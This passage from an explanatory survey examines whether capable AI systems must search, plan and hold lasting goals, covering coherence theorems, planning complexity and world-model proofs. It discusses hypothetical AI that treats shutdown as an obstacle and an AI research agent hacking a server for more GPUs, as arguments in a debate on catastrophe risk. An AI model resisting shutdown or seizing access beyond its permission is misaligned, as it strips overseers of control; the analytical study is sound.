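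In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Byrnes agrees that imitating people does not make a system ruthless by default, but argues that imitation has limits. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to see whether they have built new sciences, as humanity did with no outside help. The models would have nobody to imitate, so something would have to select which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks this selection would go wrong over time unless it depended on results, and that the influence of human text would fade as the selection continued.

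A commenter argued that people invent things by pursuing goals and are mostly not ruthless, so a system that imitated their way of learning might stay decent too. Byrnes replied that language models are good at imitating what a person knows before and after a month of study, but not at imitating the learning in between. Today's leading models are trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitative pretraining, so their achievements do not show what imitation alone could do.

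If sound, the prediction argument would show that a system that predicts people well must plan, at least while it is predicting someone who plans. The goals would be those of the person it was predicting. A model that writes a general's orders and then a pacifist's reply has to work out what would serve each character's aims, but it need not share them. To show that the system has a lasting goal of its own, the argument needs a further step, such as a claim that later training makes one character's aims permanent.

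### Long tasks and unforeseen obstacles

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, starts from behaviour instead of training, and says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out the oranges inside it, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Large real-world projects run into constant surprises, and a system that changed its aim after each one would rarely finish. Soares therefore regards success at long tasks and this kind of wanting as more or less the same thing.

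A detailed plan made in advance is a poor substitute for reasoning during the project. If a research project involves ten experiments with three possible results each, a complete plan has to cover 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 sequences of results, while a researcher who responds to results as they arrive has to interpret only ten. In a comment that a reader quotes under the essay, Soares calls reasoners "a way of compressing plans", which makes the argument similar to the one about mazes. *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI that could automate large scientific projects, where the obstacles are new and varied.

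Soares makes no claim about what happens inside the system. To conclude that it optimises for a goal internally, we must also assume that nothing else could produce such persistence. The robot that stepped towards the food coped with a new location without planning, so coping with one kind of change does not show that a system optimises internally. Jeremy Gillen, in a dialogue with Matt MacDermott, adds that an observer has to know the system's history to be sure that it is not repeating an old solution.

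Soares adds that the system's goal may differ from the one its developers trained it to have, just as people invented birth control even though evolution had selected them for reproduction. A system with such a goal might treat an attempt to shut it down as an obstacle. This last step assumes that the goal persists when people object to it.

Christiano questioned that assumption in the comments. A system might be very good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" and equally good at answering it for Y. Its user could then change what it pursued by changing the question. Christiano thought Soares's argument switched between two meanings of "want", since the usual arguments about danger concern wants that people cannot control or test. A defender of Soares replied that a system which wants whatever its user asks for still wants something, and that whether people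 can see and control the want is a separate question. If so, Soares's definition holds, but the goal that long tasks require need not be one that resists correction.

Another commenter described a way to train for long tasks without rewarding long-term results. A person reviews each hour of a six-month project and rates the actions by how well they seem to serve the project's objective. The system might learn to do what the reviewer thinks will work, and the long-term aim would remain with the reviewer, as it does with Hugh. The commenter accepted that this could reduce performance somewhat but thought the size of the loss was unclear.

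### Goals that depend on context

In their dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Gillen and MacDermott ask whether a system capable of long research projects would have one fixed goal. MacDermott thinks it would need to be able to pursue goals capably, but that the goal it pursued, if any, could vary with context. Suppose an AI capable of a six-month machine-learning project runs short of GPUs, the chips it uses for experiments. It could hack into a server to get more, but MacDermott finds it plausible that the AI would never consider this, because it would have learned to combine the habits of human researchers in new ways, and those habits would not include hacking.

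On this view, a system can plan in some of what it does and not in the rest. A model might choose chess moves by looking ahead but tell jokes by repeating ones it has come across. A system can also know things it doesn't use when planning. The research AI might know how to break into a server without drawing on that knowledge when it plans an experiment.

Gillen doubts that such boundaries would survive in a highly capable AI. Researchers repeatedly have to notice that they lack something and find a way to get it. An AI that made new discoveries would have practised this in thousands of situations, and looking for more GPUs would be an ordinary instance of it. Gillen claims that any truly novel six-month project has more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than the hacking plan does. If the AI can handle those parts, its habit of finding what it lacks is unlikely to fail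 on the hacking plan, where its developers would want it to.

MacDermott could not refute this but replied that patterns can depend on oddities in how a system stores its knowledge. For example, some language models can name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, cannot name her son. Gillen answered that particular facts may be hard to retrieve, but the habit of looking for whatever is missing would always be available.

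They also disagreed about whether training can add reliable limits. MacDermott imagined training a model to print only "blah" whenever the prompt contained that word, and expected it to learn a simple exception and plan normally elsewhere. Gillen came to accept this for a single word. A harder case was a model rewarded for favouring one scientist's style of research. MacDermott expected the reward to narrow the range of ideas the model considered without becoming a goal. Gillen thought that after months of work such a model might notice the ideas it was missing and correct the habit, as a good researcher would. If so, a limit that obstructs the system's research is less secure than one that is part of its goal.

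Gillen also argues that context-dependent goals are unstable. For example, someone who ignored free money every Tuesday would be annoyed about it on Wednesday and try to change. This shows how a lasting goal could replace temporary ones, but it assumes that the person still wants money on Wednesday. An AI whose goals all came from its current job would have no other goal to make it regret the previous one. A six-month project would give it a goal for six months, so the pressure Gillen describes could remove inconsistencies within the project without creating a goal that outlasts it.

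Training might still favour a single goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that a pattern of thought that applies in every context gets reinforced more often than one that applies in a few. It also says that a patchwork of motivations could score just as well in training, in which case the score would not determine whether a single goal or a patchwork emerged. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, cites AI developers' experience as evidence for something closer to the patchwork, and rejects the assumption that models must pursue "a single, coherent, narrow goal".

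A commenter on Byrnes's essay gave the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which planned ruthlessly on the board but would never have bribed a judge, because it considered only chess moves. Byrnes answered that such systems are safe only because their abilities are narrow, and that people will go on to build AI that can run companies or found new sciences. That kind of AI would have to plan about people, money and computers to do its work. Barnett and Gillen argue that the goal-directedness needed for years' worth of scientific work would be enough to cause a catastrophe if the goal were wrong, possibly before the project ended. They do not assume that the system pursues its goal optimally in every situation.

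## How large must a policy be if it never searches?

A policy that never searches can match one that does if it is large enough, as Block's conversation machine showed. Suppose the robot and the food can each be on any square of a ten-by-ten grid. A table needs a move for every combination of their positions, or 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. A program that finds shortest paths might take twenty lines, and with a map of the grid it covers all 10,000 cases. On a 100-by-100 grid, the table grows to 100 million entries, while the program stays the same.

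Walls widen the gap, as they did on the four-by-four grid. A ten-by-ten grid has 180 places for walls, which allows about 10<sup>54</sup> layouts. The program needs only a map with 180 yes-or-no entries. It can write 1 on the squares one step from the food, 2 on the unnumbered squares one step from those, and so on until it reaches the robot. The robot then follows the decreasing numbers to the food. The program is both short and fast, because it numbers each square at most once.

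However, a table is a wasteful way to write a policy. On an open grid, a robot that follows the short rule "step towards the food" also covers every case without searching. To show that a task needs search, one would have to show that no short rule can do it quickly.

### The dispute over universal plans

Planning researchers argued about this in the late 1980s. A classical planner works out a sequence of actions from a known starting state to a goal, and an unexpected event can make the sequence useless. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed giving the planner only the goal and having it prepare a reaction for every situation it anticipated. The robot would then observe its surroundings and carry out the matching reaction. Schoppers called this set of reactions a universal plan.

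Ginsberg replied in *Universal Planning* (1989) that such plans must usually be enormous. Suppose a robot has 20 sensors that each read 0 or 1, and only has to decide whether to act. The sensors distinguish 2<sup>20</sup> situations, about a million, and a plan can specify either choice in each, so there are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> possible plans. Now suppose the plan is built as a circuit of simple logic gates. By Ginsberg's formula, there are at most about 2<sup>24,000</sup> circuits with 1,000 gates, enough for only a tiny fraction of the plans. Most plans need at least 30,000 gates or so, and each extra sensor nearly doubles that number.

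Ginsberg concluded that a robot has to do some of its thinking on the spot. In one example, a robot is stacking two blocks while a baby keeps moving the first one. A person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice could depend on whose baby it is. In another example, the task is to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", and a plan made in advance would have to work from more than 362,880 starting arrangements.

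In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) answered that the count applies to arbitrary functions. Chapman added that the same reasoning would imply that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that a small program can exploit. To demonstrate this, Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of lettered blocks. Its central circuit had 152 gates, and it handled a problem with 45 blocks, which have about 10<sup>56</sup> arrangements.

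Blockhead keeps a few markers on its view of the scene. One marks the next block to copy, and another finds a block with the same letter. If other blocks are on top of that matching block, a third marker moves to the highest one, and Blockhead puts it on the table, repeating this until the matching block is clear. It then adds the matching block to the new stack and moves the first marker up one block. Blockhead has no world model and never compares plans, yet it acts correctly from every arrangement.

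The count of 152 gates excludes the visual system that moves the markers, which Chapman simplified by giving it direct access to the simulated blocks. Ginsberg had already objected to an earlier solution by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, in which special sensors reported which block to move first. Such a sensor could be doing the planning itself. But Blockhead's visual operations, such as finding a letter or moving up one block, are simple and would be useful in many tasks, so Chapman's reply succeeds for this problem. He also accepted that many tasks need plans and that Blockhead's kind of architecture is poor at solving puzzles.

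Schoppers and Ginsberg were closer in their positions than their titles suggest. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, presented universal plans as a way to save time by using more storage. Ginsberg did not object to preparing for all the reasonably likely situations, and Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, distinguished plans that cover every situation from stores of earlier planning results that cover only some. The count does not show which tasks have enough structure for a small program to handle them. Complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory a problem needs grow with its size, gives a partial answer.

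### Why no compact rule is likely to solve every problem

A standard planning problem consists of a list of facts that can be true or false, actions that change some of them, and a goal. In its general form, planning is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial memory, meaning memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. "Complete" means that planning is as hard as anything in the class, so a fast method for planning would yield a fast method for every other problem in it, and few computer scientists expect one to exist.

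*On the Size of Reactive Plans*, by Jonsson and Bäckström, showed that preparing a separate policy for each family of problems is also unlikely to avoid this difficulty, even if the preparation takes centuries. Their proof turns logic puzzles into planning problems. In a simplified version, a robot faces a panel of switches and lamps. It can set each switch up or down, but only once, and each lamp lights if at least one of three particular switches is in the position that lamp needs. The goal is to light every lamp. A policy that always succeeded when success was possible would solve the underlying logic puzzle, for which nobody knows a fast method.

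Jonsson and Bäckström proved that if policies of polynomial size and running time could do this, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, would collapse to one of its lower levels. Complexity theorists widely believe that it does not collapse. The proof does not depend on where the policies come from, so it covers a neural network after any amount of training.

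A policy can easily meet either the size limit or the time limit alone. If it can be huge, it can store the best action for every state in a decision tree. With 50 yes-or-no facts, finding the action takes at most 50 checks, but the tree may have 2<sup>50</sup> leaves. If the policy can be slow, it can be a small planner that works out a whole plan at every step, takes the first action and discards the rest. The theorem limits size and time but not method, so it does not prove that the slow computation has to be a search, although the standard methods for such puzzles do search, by trying out settings and revising them when they fail.

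### Families of problems with short policies

These results concern the worst case, and many families of problems are much easier. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) measures difficulty by how many conditions a planner has to protect while it works on the next one. Suppose block A is on block B, and the goal is to clear B. The robot clears A, empties its hand while keeping A clear, and then lifts A. It protects one condition at a time, however many blocks there are. If a problem has N possible facts and the planner never protects more than k conditions, a search backwards from the goal has to consider at most about N<sup>k+1</sup> combinations. With 1,000 facts and k = 1, that is a million, compared with the 2<sup>1,000</sup> states that 1,000 facts could describe.

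Mao and colleagues use this analysis to construct neural networks that work for any number of blocks. One construction builds the backward search into the layers, so a network can map a state directly to an action while still searching internally. Another adds a component, usually learned, that picks the right rule at each point, which makes the network smaller. They think a transformer of fixed size probably cannot solve every case of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse.

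The search can also happen earlier, during training. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) had a program search for solutions to block-stacking problems and trained a network on what it found. The network then guided later searches, which produced better training data. After training on problems with fewer than 30 blocks, the network solved problems with 488 blocks without searching. Someone who examined only the finished system might never learn that search had been used to train it.

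### Marking the decisions that need search

*Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, October 2026) separates the decisions that need search from those that do not. Each policy in the paper is a set of rules for one kind of problem. An ordinary rule may allow several actions, but all of them must keep the goal within reach, so the system can take any of them and never has to backtrack. A "choose" rule guarantees only that at least one option works, so the system tries the options in turn and backtracks when one fails.

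Sokoban shows how an ordinary rule differs from a choose rule. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. If two boxes are free to move and pushing one of them would make the puzzle unsolvable, an ordinary rule that allowed both pushes would be wrong, while a choose rule could try one and then the other. A better description of the position reduces the work, because a rule that excludes useless corners leaves fewer options to try. The search can still be long, since seven choices of seven options each give up to 7<sup>7</sup> = 823,543 sequences to examine.

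A language model wrote the policies, a second one looked for problems they failed on, and a separate checker verified them. Of the 43 policies, 32 used no choose rules and so did not search. These covered tasks such as stacking blocks and delivering parcels. They solved 1,486 of 1,500 test problems, while the best of three conventional planners solved 1,117. The other 11 policies, which did search, solved 223 of 390 problems. All three planners did better, and the best solved 281. On one set of 30 Sokoban problems, the learned policy solved 3 and the best planner solved 27.

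The need for search also depended on the concepts available to the policies. When Drexler and colleagues removed a feature that could describe relations among three or more objects, search appeared in policies for four kinds of problem that can be solved without search. A system might therefore search because it lacks a useful concept, and stop searching once it acquires that concept.

Drexler and colleagues also prove limits on policies of this kind. Every policy comes with a guarantee that it stops, which limits its plans to a polynomial number of steps. If one of these policies could solve every solvable Sokoban puzzle, PSPACE would be no larger than NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Few experts believe that. In the Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller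 one. No policy of this kind can solve the puzzle at every size, because the shortest solution for d disks takes 2<sup>d</sup> − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for twenty disks.

The limit for the Towers of Hanoi is unrelated to search. A known rule solves the puzzle by moving the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only legal move of another disk on the turns in between. Following the rule takes a long time but never involves comparing plans, so a task can need a very long solution without needing search.

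### Simple worlds with complicated policies

The best way to act in a world can also be complicated even when the world is simple to describe. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) proves this with a world whose state is a single number between 0 and 1, written in binary. At each step, the first digit drops off and the others move one place to the left. The agent earns a reward whenever the first digit is 1. Its only choice is whether to give up a small amount of reward to flip a digit far to the right, which will reach the front many steps later.

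If the agent looks about 20 steps ahead, its best policy is to flip whenever the 21st digit is 0. The rule for how the world changes has at most three straight-line pieces for each action, but the best action switches so often as the state increases from 0 to 1 that the policy has 2<sup>21</sup> pieces, about two million. Dong and colleagues prove that, to stay close to the best possible reward, a network with a fixed number of layers must grow exponentially wider as the number of steps increases.

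Planning with a model of the world requires much less storage. An agent that simulates ten steps and then consults a stored value function needs a function with only 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048 pieces. It takes more time, because a simple planner would compare about a thousand sequences of actions. In one randomly generated world, a network with 16,384 hidden units failed to learn a near-optimal policy, but adding three steps of planning achieved nearly the best reward.

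It is unclear how common such worlds are. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 worlds with no special structure, and 8.6% of them had policies with more than 100 pieces. Among worlds designed to fluctuate more, 68.7% had policies with more than 1,000 pieces. However, they found no realistic robotics task whose best known policy could not be represented by a large enough network.

The best policy in their constructed world also doesn't require planning. To find the 21st binary digit of a number, a program can double the number 20 times, dropping the whole part each time, and check whether the result is at least one half. The program doesn't compare actions or predict rewards, but it needs 20 steps in sequence. The network with few layers has too few steps, and planning is only one way to supply more.

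### Serial steps in a transformer

Language models face the same limit. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes information through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. A model with 100 layers runs those 100 layers in sequence for each token, whether the question is a simple sum or a hard Sokoban puzzle. Wider layers let it do more calculations at once but do not lengthen the sequence.

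Working in parallel can sometimes make up for this. In the graph search proof described earlier, each extra layer roughly doubled how far ahead the transformer could look. But nobody knows how to shorten every task this way. In the scrambling game from the debate about rules of thumb, each scramble starts from the result of the previous one, so there is no evident way to do all ten at once.

Written reasoning lifts the limit because each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next. If a model with 100 layers writes 1,000 tokens before answering, it can do up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence. Only the written tokens carry results from the last layer back to the first, so the model has to write down whatever it will need, such as a partial sum or a list of moves that have already failed.

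The extra steps allow search but don't require it. A model can use them to carry out a long multiplication, or to try a plan and backtrack when it fails. They also don't make hard problems easy. A model that reasons at length is like Jonsson and Bäckström's small planner, which stays within the size limit by taking more time. On the worst problems, the model could need more tokens than it could generate in any practical amount of time.

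### Where search is needed, and for how long

Search is hardest to avoid when early mistakes are permanent, no quick test distinguishes good choices from bad ones, and the system has to succeed nearly every time. Reliably solving large Sokoban puzzles meets all three conditions. If some failures are acceptable, rules of thumb may be enough even for these puzzles.

Elsewhere, search is one way to use more time in exchange for less storage and training. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a controller to reach a destination as soon as possible by deciding at each point whether to react immediately or stop and plan. If planning takes half a time unit per step, a ten-step plan takes 5 units to make and 10 to carry out, so reacting is faster if it gets there in 14 moves or fewer. The controller reached its goals sooner than systems that always planned or always reacted. As the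 reactive policy learned from the planner's examples, the controller planned less and moved towards always reacting.

No theorem settles whether scientific research or running a company requires search. Both include scheduling and design problems that are hard in their general form, and both keep producing situations that nobody has prepared for. A system that did such work well would probably have to search somewhere, but it could hand the hardest problems to a separate planning program, so the search would happen outside the network.

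None of this requires the system to keep a goal after the task is over. Drexler and colleagues' system reads the goal from the description of each problem, stops when it has a plan, and applies the same rules to the next problem with a different goal. A Sokoban puzzle is hard because of how the boxes obstruct one another, and it is equally hard whether the system's goal of moving them is permanent or lasts only for that puzzle.

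The need for search is a problem for the strict version of Christiano's proposal, in which no step inside the agent aims at an outcome. An approval-directed agent that solved large Sokoban puzzles would probably have to test moves by whether they led to a solution, even if Hugh approved of every test. It would still fit a looser version, which Christiano also considered safe, in which the agent pursues a goal internally only to choose its next action.

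## What do theorems prove about the inside of a rational or capable agent?

The complexity results limit how small and fast a policy can be on hard problems. Other theorems assume that an agent behaves well and derive what else must be true of it. The older ones show that an agent with consistent choices acts as if it were maximising a numerical score, and writers on AI safety have often taken them to mean that advanced AI will pursue goals. Theorems from the last few years show that an agent able to reach many different goals must encode an accurate model of its world.

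### Choices that lose money

Suppose a trader prefers bananas to apples, cherries to bananas and apples to cherries, and will pay a penny for each swap to a preferred fruit. Starting with an apple, the trader pays a penny for a banana, another for a cherry and a third to get the apple back. Repeating this cycle a thousand times would cost the trader £30. Philosophers call this a money pump. The trader is following a dominated strategy, which means, as Shah explains in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, that some other strategy never does worse and certainly does better in at least one situation. Refusing every swap is such a strategy.

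Coherence arguments use cases like this to show that an agent should choose consistently. Their best-known mathematical support is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with known chances, and it assumes four things about them:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
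- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, which rules out the trader's cycle.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two lotteries does not change which one the agent prefers.

If all four hold, an observer can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For example, suppose an apple has utility 1 and a cherry has utility 0. If the agent is indifferent between a banana and a gamble with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a cherry, the banana has utility 0.7.

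The observer works these numbers out from the agent's choices. The theorem proves that the choices fit the numbers, but not that the agent contains or consults them. A machine that looked up each choice in a table could satisfy all four conditions.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah argues that the conclusion also restricts behaviour very little. A utility function can score whole histories, not just their final states. If it gives 1 to the exact history that an agent produces and 0 to every other, the agent maximises it perfectly. The robot with the table of moves walked to an empty corner after someone had moved the food, but it perfectly maximised the function that gives 1 for going three squares east and three north. Hubinger and colleagues' brick counts as a maximiser for the same reason.

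Even a money pump need not be a mistake. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, compares it to air travel. A passenger who buys a round trip ends up at home with less money, but would not be worried if the airline claimed to have money-pumped them, because they care about the journey as well as where it ends.

In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah concludes that no coherence argument shows that an agent must have preferences or goals. Shah still thinks a superintelligent system would quite likely be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. A commenter added that competition might push alternative designs towards imitating goal-directed agents. Shah gave this significant weight, but replied that a chance of causing a catastrophe makes a system less efficient,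 so if developers recognised the danger, the alternatives would have a lower standard to meet.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raises a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems*. Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless its choices are consistent with maximising expected utility, although writers on AI risk often refer to such theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved what follows if an agent meets their four conditions, but they did not prove that an agent will lose anything by breaking one. For Thornley, the question is whether sufficiently advanced agents will meet the conditions.

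Completeness is the easiest condition to doubt. An agent might be unable to rank a painting against a violin, even with £1 added to the painting. It might swap the painting and the £1 for the violin, and later swap the violin for the painting alone. It would have lost £1 without ever acting against a preference. But it can avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. It would then refuse the second swap, but it still couldn't rank the painting against the violin, so no utility function would capture its preferences.

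Some readers thought Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow. They would use the term for any result showing that an agent which avoids a certain kind of self-defeat has a certain kind of consistency. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* also said that critics needed stronger arguments against completeness and against other ways of constructing money pumps. These replies defend the conditions as sensible, but the theorem still has to assume them.

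### What coherence can still tell an observer

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to make the connection is to ask whether a utility function is the simplest explanation of what an agent does. The utility function that the table-following robot counts as maximising has to spell out the robot's whole path, so it is no shorter than a description of the path. "Reach the food" is a much shorter description of the planner, and it predicts what the planner will do when the food moves.

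Grace argues that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Such a force might act on an agent that already wants something in the world, such as money. Cycles of losing trades would leave it with less, so the agent or its developers would have a reason to remove them. This pressure would not apply to an agent without such wants.

Another reply looks for content in very simple settings. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, johnswentworth (2024) starts with a cache, a program's store of answers it has already worked out, and asks what it means for those answers to be consistent. The same question applies to the robot that stores the number of steps remaining after each move. Suppose it has stored that going east from one square leaves one step, and that going back west from there also leaves one step. These numbers cannot both be right, and the robot will walk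 back and forth forever. If all its numbers are consistent with one another and with the position of the food, it will reach the food.

Coherence is therefore informative once an observer assumes something about what the agent cares about, or considers only simple goals. But the observer still learns only about the agent's behaviour, not the mechanism behind it. The robot with consistent stored numbers reaches the food as efficiently as the planner without ever comparing two routes.

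### Must a good controller contain a model?

According to *General agents contain world models*, a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed pattern of responses as a model. People usually quote the theorem as a stronger claim, which appears to reveal more about the inside of an agent: "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", where a regulator is anything that keeps a system under control.

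A fixed pattern need not contain any information about the environment. If the food always lies at the east end of a corridor, a robot that goes east on every square controls its position perfectly, but nobody could learn from this fixed response how long the corridor is or what the other moves do.

Theorems that fit beliefs to choices have a similar weakness. The statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both a utility function and a set of beliefs from sufficiently consistent choices. *General agents contain world models* points out that such beliefs may be assignable even to a policy that picks its actions at random, which requires no knowledge of the world. A theorem about what an agent has learned therefore has to connect the agent's policy to the actual world.

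### How success reveals knowledge

*General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes this connection by assuming that the agent succeeds at its tasks. The world in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it has at least two actions. From any given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the world model consists of estimates of these probabilities.

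The agent receives a goal made up of sub-goals, each of which requires a certain state or action now, on the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer. A goal's depth is the largest number of sub-goals the agent may have to complete in order. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent has to succeed at least 60% of the time. The same δ applies to every goal of depth n or less.

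Richens and colleagues prove that an observer who can question such an agent's policy can estimate each probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P = 0.5, the limit for a perfect agent is about 0.71 at n = 2, which is useless because no estimate of a 50% chance can be wrong by more than 0.5. At n = 101, the limit falls to about 0.07. It is still only 0.10 at n = 101 if the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.5). An agent that succeeds even moderately often at long tasks must therefore encode quite accurate probabilities.

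The agent may have little information about rare events. If an event's probability P is 0.001, the error limit for a perfect agent at n = 101 is about 0.0045. That is more than four times P, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a robot stands on a slippery square, where each attempt to go north succeeds with probability 0.7, which the observer doesn't know. The observer asks the robot to press a green or red button, then try to go north ten times, returning to the square after each attempt. The robot achieves the goal if it presses green and succeeds at most k times, or if it presses red and succeeds more than k times.

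The robot has to decide which is more likely before making any attempts. The chance of at most six successes is about 35%, and the chance of at most seven is about 62%. A perfect robot therefore presses red when k is 6 or less and green when k is 7 or more. The observer raises k from 0, sees the robot switch to green at 7, and infers that the probability of success is near 7 in 10. The robot never has to report a probability or carry out the attempts.

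Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the button takes one, so a goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21 and one with 50 attempts has a depth of 101. More attempts allow a finer estimate. A robot that makes mistakes may switch at the wrong value of k, but only where the two options are close enough that the worse one stays within the permitted failure rate.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Using goals with a depth setting of 50, it recovered the probabilities with an average error of 0.157 from agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 from agents trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. But Richens and colleagues had built these agents to plan with a learned model, so while the experiment shows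 that an observer can recover a model from behaviour, it does not show that an agent built without one would acquire it.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The formula gives no useful limit when n = 1, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem about myopic agents, which only have to reach a goal on their next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, no procedure can use its policy to narrow down any of the probabilities.

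Suppose two levers each switch on a lamp with the same probability. An agent that wants the lamp on can pull either, and its choice is optimal whether the probability is 10% or 90%. If one lever were better, the agent would have to pull it, but an observer could not tell from that choice how much better the lever was. The observer could not even rule out that the levers were equal, because the agent might then have pulled the same one. An optimal myopic agent might have an accurate model, but it does not need one to succeed.

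An approval-directed agent may still need a world model. Hugh's ratings depend partly on an action's likely consequences, so Arthur may need to know a great deal about the world to predict them. Whether systems trained to be myopic remain capable is an empirical question.

### Stored values for many goals

A robot that stores values for enough goals also encodes a map. In the four-by-four grid, a robot in the south-west corner can go east or north, and either move leaves it five steps from the north-east corner. If it stores only distances to that corner, an observer cannot tell from the numbers that the two moves lead to different squares. If it also stores distances to the north-west corner, the observer can tell them apart, because going east leaves the robot four steps from that corner and going north leaves it two. The two distances together identify every square on this grid.

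Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, prove general conditions under which a model of the world can be extracted from an agent's stored values. In a predictable world with finitely many states, one goal can be enough if its rewards give every state a different value. Where actions have random results, guaranteeing extraction generally requires at least as many goals as states. Their method starts with a guess about the world and adjusts it until it fits the agent's stored values.

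In practice, fewer goals were often enough. Letcher and colleagues extracted nearly perfect models of a four-room maze from one goal when moves were predictable, four goals when there was wind and 20 when there was teleporting. They also extracted a model from an agent trained to move a simulated arm to four positions, then trained new policies inside that model. These policies were close to optimal at reaching particular speeds, which the original agent had never practised. The agent's values contained enough information to plan for speeds, but the researchers had to extract the model and train the policies.

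### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed an agent that never acts at random, sees everything and meets the same standard on every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops all three assumptions. It requires only that the agent have low average regret over a set of tests, each a bet on what will happen after certain actions.

Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. An agent that always bets on it wins 80% of the time. One that bets against it 10% of the time wins 74% of the time, so its regret is 1 − 0.74/0.80 = 0.075. One that flips a coin wins half the time, for a regret of 0.375. Betting at random therefore does not let an agent do well without knowing which outcome is more likely. But if the chance is 51%, even always betting against the event gives a regret of only about 0.04, so when the odds are nearly even, low regret is little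 evidence that the agent knows which outcome is more likely.

When part of the world is hidden, the agent may also need memory. For example, a robot might meet two identical-looking junctions, where the left turn leads to food with probability 0.9 at one and 0.1 at the other. It can tell them apart only by remembering how it got there. If it meets both equally often and its memory doesn't distinguish them, it wins half of its bets on whether the left turn leads to food, whatever its strategy, while a robot that remembers wins 90%. A robot with low regret on such bets must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the junctions.

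A single bet still does not reveal the probability, because an agent will make the same bet at 60% as at 90%. Nayebi instead offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Varying that chance shows where the agent switches from one to the other. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error in the estimated probability is at most 0.05.

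Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, likewise extends the original theorem to agents that randomise their actions, provided that the failure rate is below one half. The observer's estimates are less accurate for these agents than for agents that do not randomise. Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

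Nayebi adds that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions that never affect how well it achieves its goals. If the same turn leads to food at both junctions, the robot can confuse them and still find the food. Even where a model is necessary, it may contain only what affects the agent's performance. Nayebi also proves that knowing the probabilities perfectly does not, in general, determine what would have happened after a different action. An agent might know that a drug cures 60% of patients and still not know whether a particular patient who recovered would have recovered without it.

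### Knowledge in some places and not others

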